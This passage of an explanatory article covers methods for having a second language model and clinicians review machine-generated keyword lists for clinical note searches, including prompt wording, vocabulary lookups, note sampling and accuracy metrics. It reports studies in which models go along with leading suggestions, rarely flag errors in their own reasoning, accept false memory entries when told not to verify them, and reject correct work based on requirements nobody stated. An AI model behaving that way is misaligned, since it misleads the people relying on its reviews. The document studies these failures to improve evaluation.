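Part of this gain came from dropping four questions, including the worst one, which would have raised agreement even if the wording of the others had not changed. Van der Kuil and colleagues also tested the new questions on the same studies that had guided the rewriting, and converted the experts' old answers instead of collecting new ones. Agreement was similar on two further sets of studies, but the models did not answer the old checklist for those, so the gain cannot be measured there. On the original studies, GPT-5 mini's kappa rose, but it became worse at ranking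 the studies by quality.

The mistake about the plots probably has a parallel in keyword reviews. If the prompt asks "Can this term indicate heart failure?", a model may answer yes because the term fits one situation. A single case is less likely to justify a yes to "When this term describes a patient, does the patient usually have heart failure?" Researchers can also copy the method by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with a clinician's on a few dozen terms and rewriting the definition where they disagree.

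Detailed rules can cause false flags if they do not fit every case. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models a checklist of accounting relationships and asked them to find errors in companies' financial statements. In nine of 14 runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the error-free statements. The checklist may have contributed, because it listed simplified sums and the statements did not show every component. But one model also flagged nearly everything without the checklist. In a review of keywords for high blood pressure, a rule that every term must name the disease would remove "hypertensive retinopathy", even though high blood pressure causes this eye damage.

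### Asking for confirmation or for errors

People often ask for a review with a leading question, such as "These are all correct, right?" In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with leading questions about law, finance and medicine. The neutral version of each multiple-choice question listed the options. Other versions named one of them, as in "Is this A?" or "This is A, correct?"

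| Question | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 55% to 62% |
| Names the right option | 67% to 90% |
| Names a wrong option | 28% to 61% |

A wrong suggestion hurt the small models most and did little or no harm to the largest, which had 70 billion parameters. All the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, so current models that reason at length may be less affected.

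A keyword review has to ask about a particular term, so it cannot avoid suggestion completely. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested were also more accurate on yes-or-no questions when the right answer was yes, which suggests a bias towards yes. In a review, that bias would raise the approval rate and lower the catch rate. Asking "Should the study include or exclude this term?" may reduce the bias because it names both answers, but this is a prediction.

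A reviewer catches more errors when the prompt asks it to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 scientific papers and had two open models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors after an ordinary request and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results. Alharbi does not report how many false alarms the instruction caused.

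False alarms can be a serious problem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes prompts that researchers had optimized to find errors in proofs. With these prompts, models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, a reviewer would flag about 63 of the 170 correct terms on the invented list of 200. It is probably safer to tell the reviewer what to check and that any number of the terms, including none, may be wrong.

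### The apparent source of a term

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the apparent source of a claim affects how often a model flags it. Chat systems label each piece of text with a role, such as the user's message or the model's own reasoning. The researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to identify any wrong result in its reasoning.

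In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The tests covered nine models and three kinds of arithmetic or logic task, in 12 combinations of 30 cases each. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool output | Memory entry |
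|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already flagged at least two thirds of the claims without a new label. Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, which could be chance, so the gains were not just due to a reminder of the claim.

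General warnings did not help either. Telling Qwen2.5 that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%, and warning it about its arithmetic lowered the rate to zero. The model often recalculated the right answer without naming the wrong one. The wording of the audit request also mattered. When the claim was in a memory entry, five wordings produced rates between 40% and 70%.

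The experiment measured how often models flagged wrong claims, not how often their final answers were right. When Chen and colleagues checked the final answers of the two largest open models on arithmetic, 70% to 77% were already right without a new label, and no label changed that significantly. This matters less for a keyword review, where the reviewer's job is to flag incorrect terms. It is more limiting that every claim was wrong, because the results can't show how often a model would flag correct ones. A model that rejected anything with an outside label would have scored perfectly. The claims also had definite answers, which many borderline clinical terms lack.

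The results still support pasting the list into a new conversation as material from the user, instead of asking the model to check "your list above". They also fit Tsui's results with planted errors.

One sentence in a prompt can make a model much more likely to accept a false claim. On arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5 adopted a wrong memory entry in only 3.3% of cases, but in 70% when the prompt included an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A reviewer's prompt should therefore not describe the list as "validated" or "approved by our clinicians", although nobody has measured how those phrases affect the review of keyword lists.

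### The author's name and reasons

Evidence is mixed on whether naming a text's author biases a model reviewing it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the prompt gave no source, but this agreement broke down when the prompt attributed a statement to another model or to a person of a particular nationality. Alharbi found that adding prestigious or obscure affiliations to scientific papers changed neither the review scores nor the share of planted errors caught. Rating political statements may leave more room for bias than finding planted errors. The reviewer doesn't need the author's name to judge whether a term belongs in a keyword list, so the prompt can leave it out.

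The generator's reasons are harder to judge, because they may contain useful information. For "lisinopril", the generator might write "a common treatment for high blood pressure", which is true but omits the drug's use in heart failure. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by adding a fact from the case that pointed towards a wrong option. This did little harm when the question itself was neutral, but the test used facts from the case, not arguments written to justify an answer.

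A confident tone can also discourage checking, at least in people. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. Participants detected fewer errors when the wording was confident. A reviewing model may react differently, but it is safer to collect its verdicts first and then show it the generator's reasons only for terms the two models disagree on.

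### One term at a time or the whole list

No study described here compares reviewing keywords one at a time with reviewing the whole list, but reviewing them one at a time should catch a larger share of the errors. A request to check 200 terms at once resembles Chen and colleagues' general audit request, which often produced no comment on the wrong claim. With a separate question about each term, the reviewer has to judge every one.

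The surrounding terms can also influence the verdict. On a list full of phrases containing "hypertension", "portal hypertension" looks like it belongs, even though it means high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver. A reviewer that is given the term alone has only the definition to compare it with, but it cannot detect duplicates or apply the same standard to two similar terms.

Sending the reviewer batches of about ten terms in random order is a reasonable compromise, and a 200-term list then needs 20 calls instead of 200. The prompt should number the terms and require a verdict for each one. If the reviewer lists only the errors, researchers cannot tell whether it approved the other terms or skipped them. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends checking that every item has exactly one valid answer before calculating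 results.

### Verdicts, explanations and corrections

The experiment by Jin and Chen shows how much the required output can matter. All three prompts contained the same program and requirement. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected in the collection with the largest effect for GPT-4o:

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
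|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation had no consistent effect, but every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs with the longest prompt, up from 184, while the faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. In 14% of the explanations for wrong rejections, the models relied on an unstated requirement.

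A keyword prompt that says "correct any mistakes" may have the same effect, since the reviewer has to find a mistake before it can correct one. Researchers can ask for replacements later, and only for terms they have decided to remove. The order of the output may matter too. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not help the model decide. Van der Kuil and colleagues asked for a short rationale and supporting quotations first. That seems better for a reviewer, but neither study compared the two orders.

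An "uncertain" verdict is useful when the answer depends on information the reviewer doesn't have. Panda found 119 test cases in which the altered figure did not appear in the statement shown to the model, and relabelled them "not enough information". "CA" on a cancer list is similar, because only the surrounding note can show what it means. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to count "uncertain" verdicts as approvals, which lowers the catch rate, or as flags, which raises both the catch rate and the false-flag rate.

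A graded scale gives more control. Saha and Edgcomb had models rate the evidence for a condition in synthetic mental health notes from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favor), and chose the cutoff afterwards. Here is an invented example for a list with 30 wrong terms and 170 right ones:

| Flag terms that score | Wrong terms caught | Right terms flagged | Catch rate minus false-flag rate |
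|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 10 | 4 | 31 points |
| −1 or lower | 16 | 10 | 47 points |
| 0 or lower | 22 | 40 | 50 points |

The last column is the Youden index, which Saha and Edgcomb used to choose their cutoffs. It is highest in the bottom row, but choosing that row over the middle one would mean checking 30 more right terms to catch six more wrong ones. If clinicians have little time, the middle row may be the better choice.

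### Expert personas and examples

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. Saha and Edgcomb recommend giving it a clinical role, such as a documentation reviewer, but do not compare prompts with and without one. The closest test, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed between the prompts on several questions. Either the role or the added steps could have caused this.

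A persona cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, so it probably won't help with errors caused by missing knowledge. It could still make the reviewer stricter or more lenient. Researchers who use one should keep it the same throughout and report it with the rest of the prompt.

Examples of right and wrong terms, meant to show where the threshold lies, can make a model a worse judge. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of models that judge clinical text. In one, adding examples to the prompt lowered the performance of GPT-4o and other models that scored summaries of patient records. In another, examples reduced a GPT-4o judge's average error in scoring answers to medical questions from 1.20 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 3, and written scoring guidelines reduced it further to 0.62. That study used only 94 sets of questions and answers and compared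 the judge with a single human reviewer.

Written guidelines have more consistent support. Genovese and colleagues also describe a study of online therapy sessions in which detailed guidelines raised the average correlation between models' and people's ratings by about 24%. For a keyword review, it makes sense to write the rule first and add examples only if they improve the results on a separate set of terms. The examples should include borderline terms that belong on the list as well as some that don't, because a reviewer shown only wrong terms may learn to flag too much.

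### Two prompts for the same ten terms

Suppose researchers want to find adults with long-term high blood pressure. The first prompt invites approval:

> You are a world-renowned cardiologist. An expert colleague compiled these search terms for hypertension because doctors often use them for patients with high blood pressure: hypertension, high blood pressure, HTN, essential hypertension, hypertensive retinopathy, elevated BP, white coat hypertension, pulmonary hypertension, portal hypertension, lisinopril. These are all correct, right? Please fix any mistakes.

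The second gives a definition and neutral verdicts:

> A study will search the notes of adult outpatients for people with a diagnosis of long-term high blood pressure in the body's main arteries.
>
> Include a term if at least 90% of the adults whose notes use it about them have this diagnosis. Complications of the condition can count. A single high reading does not count, and neither do readings that are high only in the clinic. Do not add other criteria. A separate program will handle negation and family history.
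>
> Any number of these terms may belong, including all or none. For each numbered term, give a one-sentence reason, then one verdict: include, exclude or cannot tell. Do not suggest replacements.
>
> 1. portal hypertension
> 2. HTN
> 3. elevated BP
> 4. hypertensive retinopathy
> 5. lisinopril
> 6. hypertension
> 7. white coat hypertension
> 8. essential hypertension
> 9. pulmonary hypertension
> 10. high blood pressure

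Under the second prompt's definition, terms 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 belong and the others do not. The first prompt gives no definition, so a reviewer could reasonably accept or reject some of the terms. One example is "white coat hypertension", which means blood pressure readings that are high only in the clinic.

Nobody has tested these two prompts, so every effect in the table is a prediction:

| Change in the second prompt | Predicted effect | Basis |
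|---|---|---|
| Definition and 90% threshold | Higher catch rate and fewer false flags on borderline terms | Checklist study by van der Kuil and colleagues |
| No "correct, right?" | Higher catch rate, especially with small models | Multiple-choice tests by Kim and colleagues |
| No author or reasons | Higher catch rate if the model would have deferred to the expert | Mixed evidence on named sources |
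| A verdict for every term, in mixed order | Fewer skipped terms | Reasoning only |
| "Cannot tell" | Fewer guesses, but more terms for a person to check | Reasoning, with a parallel in Panda's benchmark |
| No request for fixes | Fewer false flags, perhaps with a slightly lower catch rate | Code reviews by Jin and Chen |
| No persona | Little change | No direct test |

A team could test these predictions by running both prompts several times on terms that clinicians have already judged. To find out which feature made the difference, it would have to change them one at a time. It should also use different terms to refine the prompt and to score it, as Saha and Edgcomb did with notes, using 100 to write the prompt and 200 others for the evaluation.

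## Giving the reviewer vocabularies, real notes and clinicians

Outside material may contradict both the generator and the reviewer, so it can supply knowledge that both models lack and that no prompt can provide. If two models accept "vomiting" on a list for nausea, a third may well agree. Researchers would see the mistake in a batch of notes containing "vomiting, denies nausea".

### Looking up terms in a vocabulary

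The simplest check is a program that searches a vocabulary for each term and its listed synonyms. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, ran this check on thousands of pairs written by ChatGPT, each linking a disease with a drug, a symptom or a gene. The program found 91% of the drug names but only 61% of the symptom names.

Most of the difference came from wording. ChatGPT often used everyday phrases, such as "facial redness" where the vocabulary had "inflammation", and "sad mood" where it had "depression". It also added detail ("rapid weight loss" instead of "weight loss") or merged two findings into one phrase. The prompt may have encouraged the everyday phrasing, because its single example gave "Nosebleed" as the symptom of "Epistaxis", the medical word for a nosebleed.

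A failed lookup is therefore a poor reason to delete a keyword. Clinicians write "rapid weight loss" in notes, and a search of those notes has to include the phrases they use. Deleting every unmatched term would have removed 39% of the symptom names, probably including some of the most useful ones.

Codes are different, since a code that does not exist cannot match anything. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found that some of the models' invalid SNOMED CT codes were retired or came from another country's edition. Old records may still contain retired codes, so the program should search earlier and national editions before treating a code as invented.

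Hamed and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's identifiers were often invalid or duplicated, even though most of the names were right. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* found that the risk is greatest for terms that seldom appear in publications. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the model only for names and having a program copy the identifiers from the vocabulary.

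A successful lookup proves only that the term exists. Hamed and colleagues print sample records that pair breast cancer with carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma with zidovudine (an HIV drug) and high cholesterol with fluoxetine (an antidepressant). Every name is real, but none of the drugs is a standard treatment for the disease beside it. "Pulmonary hypertension" would likewise pass a lookup on any list, because it is a real term.

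### Matching by meaning

Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, tried to match the symptom names that an exact lookup misses. They generated 10,000 new disease-symptom pairs and processed each symptom as follows:

1. A program converts every term in the Symptom Ontology, a public vocabulary of symptoms, into numbers that represent its meaning.
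2. It converts the generated symptom in the same way and retrieves the 30 vocabulary terms closest to it.
3. Seven small open models each receive the symptom and the 30 candidates, and choose the best match.
4. The program counts the votes. Four or more votes for the same term make a majority.

All 10,000 symptoms received a match. At least four models agreed on 76.85% of them, and two or three agreed on the rest. Hamed and Rocha conclude that the method reduced hallucination to zero.

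This is true only in the sense that a model choosing from a supplied list does not invent vocabulary terms. It can still choose the wrong one. Hamed and Rocha published 20 of the matches that had only two or three votes, including these:

| Generated symptom | Chosen match | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| pulmonary hemorrhage | bronchopulmonary bleeding | None |
| butterfly rash | rash | Too broad, since a butterfly rash is a typical sign of lupus |
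| frequent pneumothorax | pleuritic chest pain | A collapsed lung is not the same as the pain it can cause |
| copper deposition | caseation | Caseation is a form of tissue death, typical of tuberculosis |
| copper-coloredwillappearinjson | darkening of skin | The "symptom" is garbled model output |

The last row is the most worrying, because an exact lookup would have rejected the garbled text, but the vote matched it to a plausible symptom. A prompt for this kind of matching should include an instruction to answer "none of these" when no candidate fits.

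Hamed and Rocha's 76.85% is a rate of agreement between models. They did not measure accuracy against human judgment. They drew several random samples of 20 from the matches without a majority and looked up the chosen terms in an online vocabulary browser. They describe these matches as correct, but give no error rate and report no similar check of the majority matches.

Agreement between two of the seven models is very weak evidence. If all seven chose at random from 30 candidates, the probability that at least two would agree is:

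1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24) ÷ 30⁷ ≈ 0.53

If only six of the candidates were plausible and each of the seven models chose one of those, at least two would have to agree. Four matching votes are much less likely to occur by chance, but they can still reflect a shared error. Two of the models belonged to Google's Gemma family and two to Alibaba's Qwen family. All seven also saw the same 30 candidates, so none could choose the right term if the search had missed it.

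Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OntologyAligner*, did measure the accuracy of a similar method. Their system retrieves candidates from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, and a language model ranks them. They tested it on 13,390 phrases with known answers:

| Wording of the phrase | Top choice correct |
|---|---|
| Same words as a vocabulary entry | 99.92% |
| No words in common with the right entry | 58.13% |
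| All phrases | 86.75% |

The method is thus least reliable for the phrases where it would be most useful, since an exact lookup already handles the easy ones. A better language model may not help much. The four models that Song and colleagues compared on a smaller set differed in accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

*Profiling Hallucinations* reports a worse result. When the models chose from five retrieved candidates, invented codes almost disappeared, but only 16% to 20% of the answers were right. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers' employer sells a competing program, which helped label the reference data.

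Matching by meaning can show a reviewer what an unfamiliar phrase probably refers to, but not whether the phrase belongs on the list. The match should not replace the original wording, because changing "butterfly rash" to "rash", for example, would turn a specific keyword into a very broad one.

### Searching the medical literature

A vocabulary lookup checks each term separately. To check the link between two terms, Hamed and colleagues searched abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared together in at least one abstract. Using abstracts from 2020 to 2024, they verified 90% of the disease-drug pairs and 62% of the disease-symptom pairs.

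This can expose a term that has no known connection with the condition, but a single shared abstract is weak evidence of a connection. If a disease appears in 2,000 of 250,000 abstracts and an unrelated drug appears in 500, about 2,000 × 500 ÷ 250,000 = 4 abstracts would contain both by chance. An abstract reporting that the drug does not work would also count. A better test would be to check whether the terms appear together much more often than chance predicts, and then have someone read a few of the abstracts.

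A failed search is hard to interpret too. Hamed and colleagues treat an unverified pair as untested rather than wrong. For example, they found very few abstracts linking hypertensive heart disease with losartan, although losartan is a common treatment for high blood pressure. Everyday phrases are also hard to find in abstracts, which use formal language just as vocabularies do. A phrase like "sad mood" could therefore fail both checks for the same reason, so the second failure would add little evidence against it.

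### Reading the matches in real notes

Searching real notes shows which passages a keyword matches. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) describes a simple way to collect these passages. The researchers had 55 keywords for language that may stigmatize patients, such as "noncompliant". A program searched discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and extracted a 200-character window around each match. The researchers then took five random passages per keyword, 275 in total.

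The same search in 225,103 notes on births in New York found only 42 of the 55 keywords. A term that matches nothing in one collection is therefore not necessarily wrong, because it may matter in another.

Five passages are enough to reveal a badly ambiguous keyword but can miss one that only occasionally matches the wrong thing. If one match in ten is wrong, all five passages will look fine 59% of the time. *Financial Burden in Adults With Chronic Illness in Switzerland* used larger samples in a keyword search of interview transcripts. The researchers read every passage in categories with up to 50 matches and 50 random passages in larger ones, then dropped terms whose matches had inconsistent meanings.

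Reading the passages also helps researchers choose the right fix. If many matches for "CA" turn out to be "CA 125", a blood test, the program can ignore that phrase and keep the other matches. If most matches come from a printed form that appears in every patient's record, the program can skip the form.

A language model can do some of this reading if it is given the definition, the keyword and a batch of passages, but notes contain private information. Lotspeich and colleagues avoided this problem by sending Gemini no patient data, and they suggest using a locally run model to work on the records themselves.

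Reading matched passages cannot reveal a missing term, so someone also has to read whole notes. In the Swiss study, the researchers read 33 full transcripts to look for expressions their keywords had missed.

Notes can contain wording that is missing from both the vocabulary and the models' lists. In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, Covid-19 notes included expressions for fever that neither the UMLS nor the language models' lexicon contained. The models did recognize "increase in temperature", which the UMLS lacked. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes a model that missed a nursing home because the note used an informal, shortened name. Such a name would probably be familiar to local staff but not to a second model.

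Reading random notes is slow if the condition is rare. It should be more efficient to start with patients who have a diagnosis code for the condition but whose notes match none of the keywords. Some of these codes will be wrong, but the notes of correctly coded patients are a good place to look for missing terms.

Testing a keyword list for missing terms does not detect wrong ones. In *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, keywords written by two models covered every relevant passage, but the researchers did not measure the keywords' precision. A list that included very common words, such as "the", might also have covered every passage.

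### Asking clinicians

A study of poor mobility needs someone who understands both the condition and the study's purpose to decide whether to include multiple sclerosis. Vocabularies and notes do not provide the answer.

In *Checklist and guidance on creating codelists for routinely collected health data research*, Matthewman, Andresen and colleagues (2024) recommend that clinical reviewers read the definition first and then judge each code. The reviewers should also see the search terms and exclusion terms behind the list, since they may otherwise overlook missing codes. Matthewman and colleagues suggest keeping doubtful codes in the draft because removing a code during review is easier than adding one. The same reasoning favors asking a model for too many terms at first.

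Clinicians will disagree about some terms, so researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. Lotspeich and colleagues kept the 82% of codes that at least one of two clinicians endorsed. In *Identifying clinical features in primary care electronic health record studies* (Watson, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017), practitioners reached a consensus through a modified Delphi process, a structured method for settling disagreements between experts. They also marked uncertain codes so that researchers could test whether including them changed the results.

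Aslam and colleagues require at least two clinicians to review a list if no reviewed version exists, or if researchers have combined or shortened reviewed lists for a new purpose. Only published lists that the team reuses unchanged can skip this review. By the same reasoning, a new list from a language model needs clinician review even if another model has approved it.

### Rechecking the terms that a model rejects

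If clinicians cannot review the whole list, they can at least check the terms that the reviewing model rejects. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used this step when building a set of reworded medical exam questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 questions, and smaller models removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Two other models reviewed the remaining 1,776 versions and rejected 23. A clinician re-examined those 23 and reinstated eight.

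According to the clinician, more than a third of the models' rejections were therefore mistaken. The clinician's second review may not have been very independent, because the same clinician had already judged all 1,776 versions without seeing the models' verdicts, and had rejected 15 that time too. The task was also much easier than reviewing a keyword list, since nearly all the rewordings were acceptable.

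The design is still useful for keyword lists. In the invented list of 200 terms, the reviewer flagged 12 wrong terms and 10 right ones. If a clinician judges all 22 correctly, the right terms go back on the list:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 85% | 77% |
| Delete every flagged term | 90% | 73% |
| Delete only the terms that the clinician rejects | 90% | 77% |

The clinician makes 22 judgments instead of 200 and prevents the loss of recall. But the 18 wrong terms the reviewer approved are still on the list, so the clinician also needs to check some of the approved terms.

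Clinical judgments can also be wrong. *irAE-GPT* describes a search for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in which a second reading found that 22 of 261 apparent false positives were real cases the human annotators had missed. In the study of long-term care, 35 of the model's apparent errors turned out to be human errors. When a clinician and a model disagree, it is worth showing the clinician the matched passages and asking again. The clinician should make the first judgment before seeing the model's verdict, so that the verdict cannot influence it.

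### Dividing the work

The following division uses clinicians mainly for decisions that depend on medical knowledge or on the purpose of the study:

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Find duplicates and invalid codes, count matches and extract passages | A program |
| Explain unfamiliar terms and sort passages by meaning | A language model, with a person checking a sample |
| Judge flagged, uncertain and borderline terms | A clinician |
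| Judge the terms that match the most records, even if the model approves them | A clinician |
| Look for missing local wording in whole notes | Someone who works with those notes |

Counting the matches before deciding what to include shows which decisions matter most. Matthewman and colleagues give the example of a list for atopic eczema in British primary care. The full list matched 17.4 million database entries, but its codes for definite atopic eczema matched only 6.4 million. The decision about whether to include the less certain codes therefore mattered much more than the decision about any rare code.

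A term's total can be misleading, however, because several terms may match the same patients. A better guide is the number of patients whom no other term on the list would find. These invented counts are for the ten blood pressure terms used earlier to compare prompts:

| Term | Patients matched | Patients matched by no other term |
|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| HTN | 5,200 | 1,900 |
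| lisinopril | 2,400 | 600 |
| high blood pressure | 1,500 | 400 |
| elevated BP | 800 | 350 |
| hypertensive retinopathy | 40 | 5 |
| essential hypertension | 1,100 | 0 |
| pulmonary hypertension | 300 | 0 |
| white coat hypertension | 120 | 0 |
| portal hypertension | 90 | 0 |

A clinician with little time should start at the top of the list. "Lisinopril" and "elevated BP" do not meet the study's definition, and deleting both would remove at least 950 patients, although some may have high blood pressure.

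Deleting "pulmonary hypertension", "white coat hypertension" and "portal hypertension" from the list would not remove any patients from the results, because a search for "hypertension" would still find their notes. A reviewer could therefore correctly flag all three terms without improving the search. To keep these patients out, the program has to ignore "hypertension" when it appears inside one of those phrases. Matthewman and colleagues use exclusion terms this way for eczema, where words such as "contact" and "seborrhoeic" identify other forms of the disease.

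The program should recount after each change. If two wrong terms match the same 500 patients and no other term does, both show zero in the last column, but deleting only one leaves all 500 patients in the study. Terms that match no records can wait, as long as the researchers mark them as unreviewed before sharing the list with another hospital.

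## Measuring whether the review worked

A model review usually first produces an approval rate, the share of listed terms that the reviewer accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reporting such raw scores as common practice when one model judges another's answers. The approval rate counts every term the reviewer accepts, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy, though it is easy to mistake for it.

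### Approval, precision and recall

The reviewer's verdicts on the invented list of 200 terms divide it into four groups:

| | Right terms | Wrong terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 160 | 18 | 178 |
| Flagged | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The reviewer approved 178 of the 200 terms, an approval rate of 89%, but 18 of those 178 (10.1%) are wrong. Deleting the 22 flagged terms raises precision from 85% to 89.9%. It also lowers recall from 77.3% to 72.7%, measured against all 220 correct terms, including those missing from the list.

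It is a coincidence that the approval rate is so close to the final precision. Other reviewers could also flag 22 terms and leave a much better or worse list:

| The 22 flagged terms | Wrong terms left | Precision after deletion | Recall after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 8 | 95.5% | 77.3% |
| 12 wrong, 10 right | 18 | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Picked at random | about 27 | 85% | 69% |
| All right | 30 | 83.1% | 67.3% |

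All four reviewers have an approval rate of 89%. To tell them apart, researchers need the catch rate (*c*), the false-flag rate (*f*) and the share of terms that were wrong before the review (*w*). The share of approved terms that are wrong is then:

error left after review = *w*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *w* is 0.15, *c* is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 and *f* is 10 ÷ 170 = 0.059, which gives 0.09 ÷ 0.89 = 10.1%. The denominator, 0.89, is the approval rate. The result depends heavily on the share of wrong terms in the original list. If 40% of the terms had been wrong, the same reviewer would have approved 80% of the list, and 30% of the approved terms would have been wrong.

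Lee and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse, to estimate how many of the original answers were right. In the terms used here, their correction is:

precision before review = (approval rate + *c* − 1) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this gives 0.29 ÷ 0.341 = 85%, which is correct. If a reviewer approves everything, its approval rate is 100% regardless of the list's quality, and the correction fails because *c* and *f* are both zero.

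The correction is also unreliable when the reviewer is weak. It divides by the Youden index, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that small errors in the measured rates have a large effect when this index is low. If the team had measured a catch rate of 50% instead of 40%, a difference of only three terms out of 30, the estimated precision would be 88%. With a catch rate of 30%, it would be 79%.

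A team also can't safely measure the two rates on one generator's list and apply them to another's. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions, and the judge's Youden index was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison, reusing the rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

For a single keyword list, having a clinician judge some of the terms is usually simpler than estimating precision from the reviewer's approvals. If a team measured how often the reviewer approved wrong terms and right terms, using 30 wrong and 170 right ones, and applied those rates to a new list of 200 terms with the same overall approval rate, the 95% interval around the estimated precision would extend about 17 percentage points either way. If a clinician judged 60 random terms from the new list instead, the interval would extend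 about 9 points either way.

### Kappa between generator and reviewer

Cohen's kappa between a generator and its reviewer is always zero or undefined, so reporting it does not improve on the approval rate.

As *Beyond kappa* explains, kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

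To find the expected agreement, one multiplies the shares of terms that the two raters accept, does the same for the shares they reject, and adds the results. The generator has in effect accepted every term on the list, so its shares are 1 and 0. If the reviewer accepts a share *a*:

1. They agree whenever the reviewer accepts a term, so observed agreement is *a*.
2. Expected agreement is 1 × *a* + 0 × (1 − *a*), which is also *a*.
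3. Kappa is therefore (*a* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) = 0.

If the reviewer approves everything, *a* is 1 and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A perfect reviewer and one that flags terms at random would both have a kappa of zero on this list. A paper that reports a positive kappa between the two models must have used a different set of terms, such as one that includes terms the generator rejected.

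Kappa is informative when it compares the reviewer with clinicians, who accept some terms and reject others. In the example, the reviewer agrees with the correct verdict on 172 of 200 terms (86%). Expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.89 + 0.15 × 0.11 = 0.773, so kappa is 0.38. The 86% agreement is only one percentage point more than a reviewer would get by approving the whole list, which would give a kappa of zero.

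Even this kappa is hard to compare across lists. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a paradox in which two raters agree on most items but have a low kappa because nearly all the items fall into one category. If only 5% of the terms on the list were wrong, a reviewer with the same catch rate and false-flag rate would agree with the correct verdict more often (91%), but its kappa would fall to 0.27. The catch rate and false-flag rate describe the reviewer directly and do not change merely because a list contains fewer wrong terms.

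### Having clinicians judge a sample

Measuring the two rates requires someone to judge approved terms as well as flagged ones. Clinicians should receive both kinds in random order, with the study's definition but without either model's verdict. They can judge a random sample of the approved terms, and all the flagged terms if there are few.

The team then has to scale up the results for the approved terms. Suppose clinicians judge all 22 flagged terms and 60 of the 178 approved ones:

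| | Flagged terms | Approved terms in the sample | Estimate for all approved terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 6 | 17.8 |
| Right | 10 | 54 | 160.2 |

The catch rate is 12 ÷ (12 + 17.8) = 40%. Without scaling up, it would appear to be 12 ÷ 18 = 67%, because the sample covers all the errors the reviewer caught but only a third of those it missed. The false-flag rate would also be wrong, at 16% instead of 6%.

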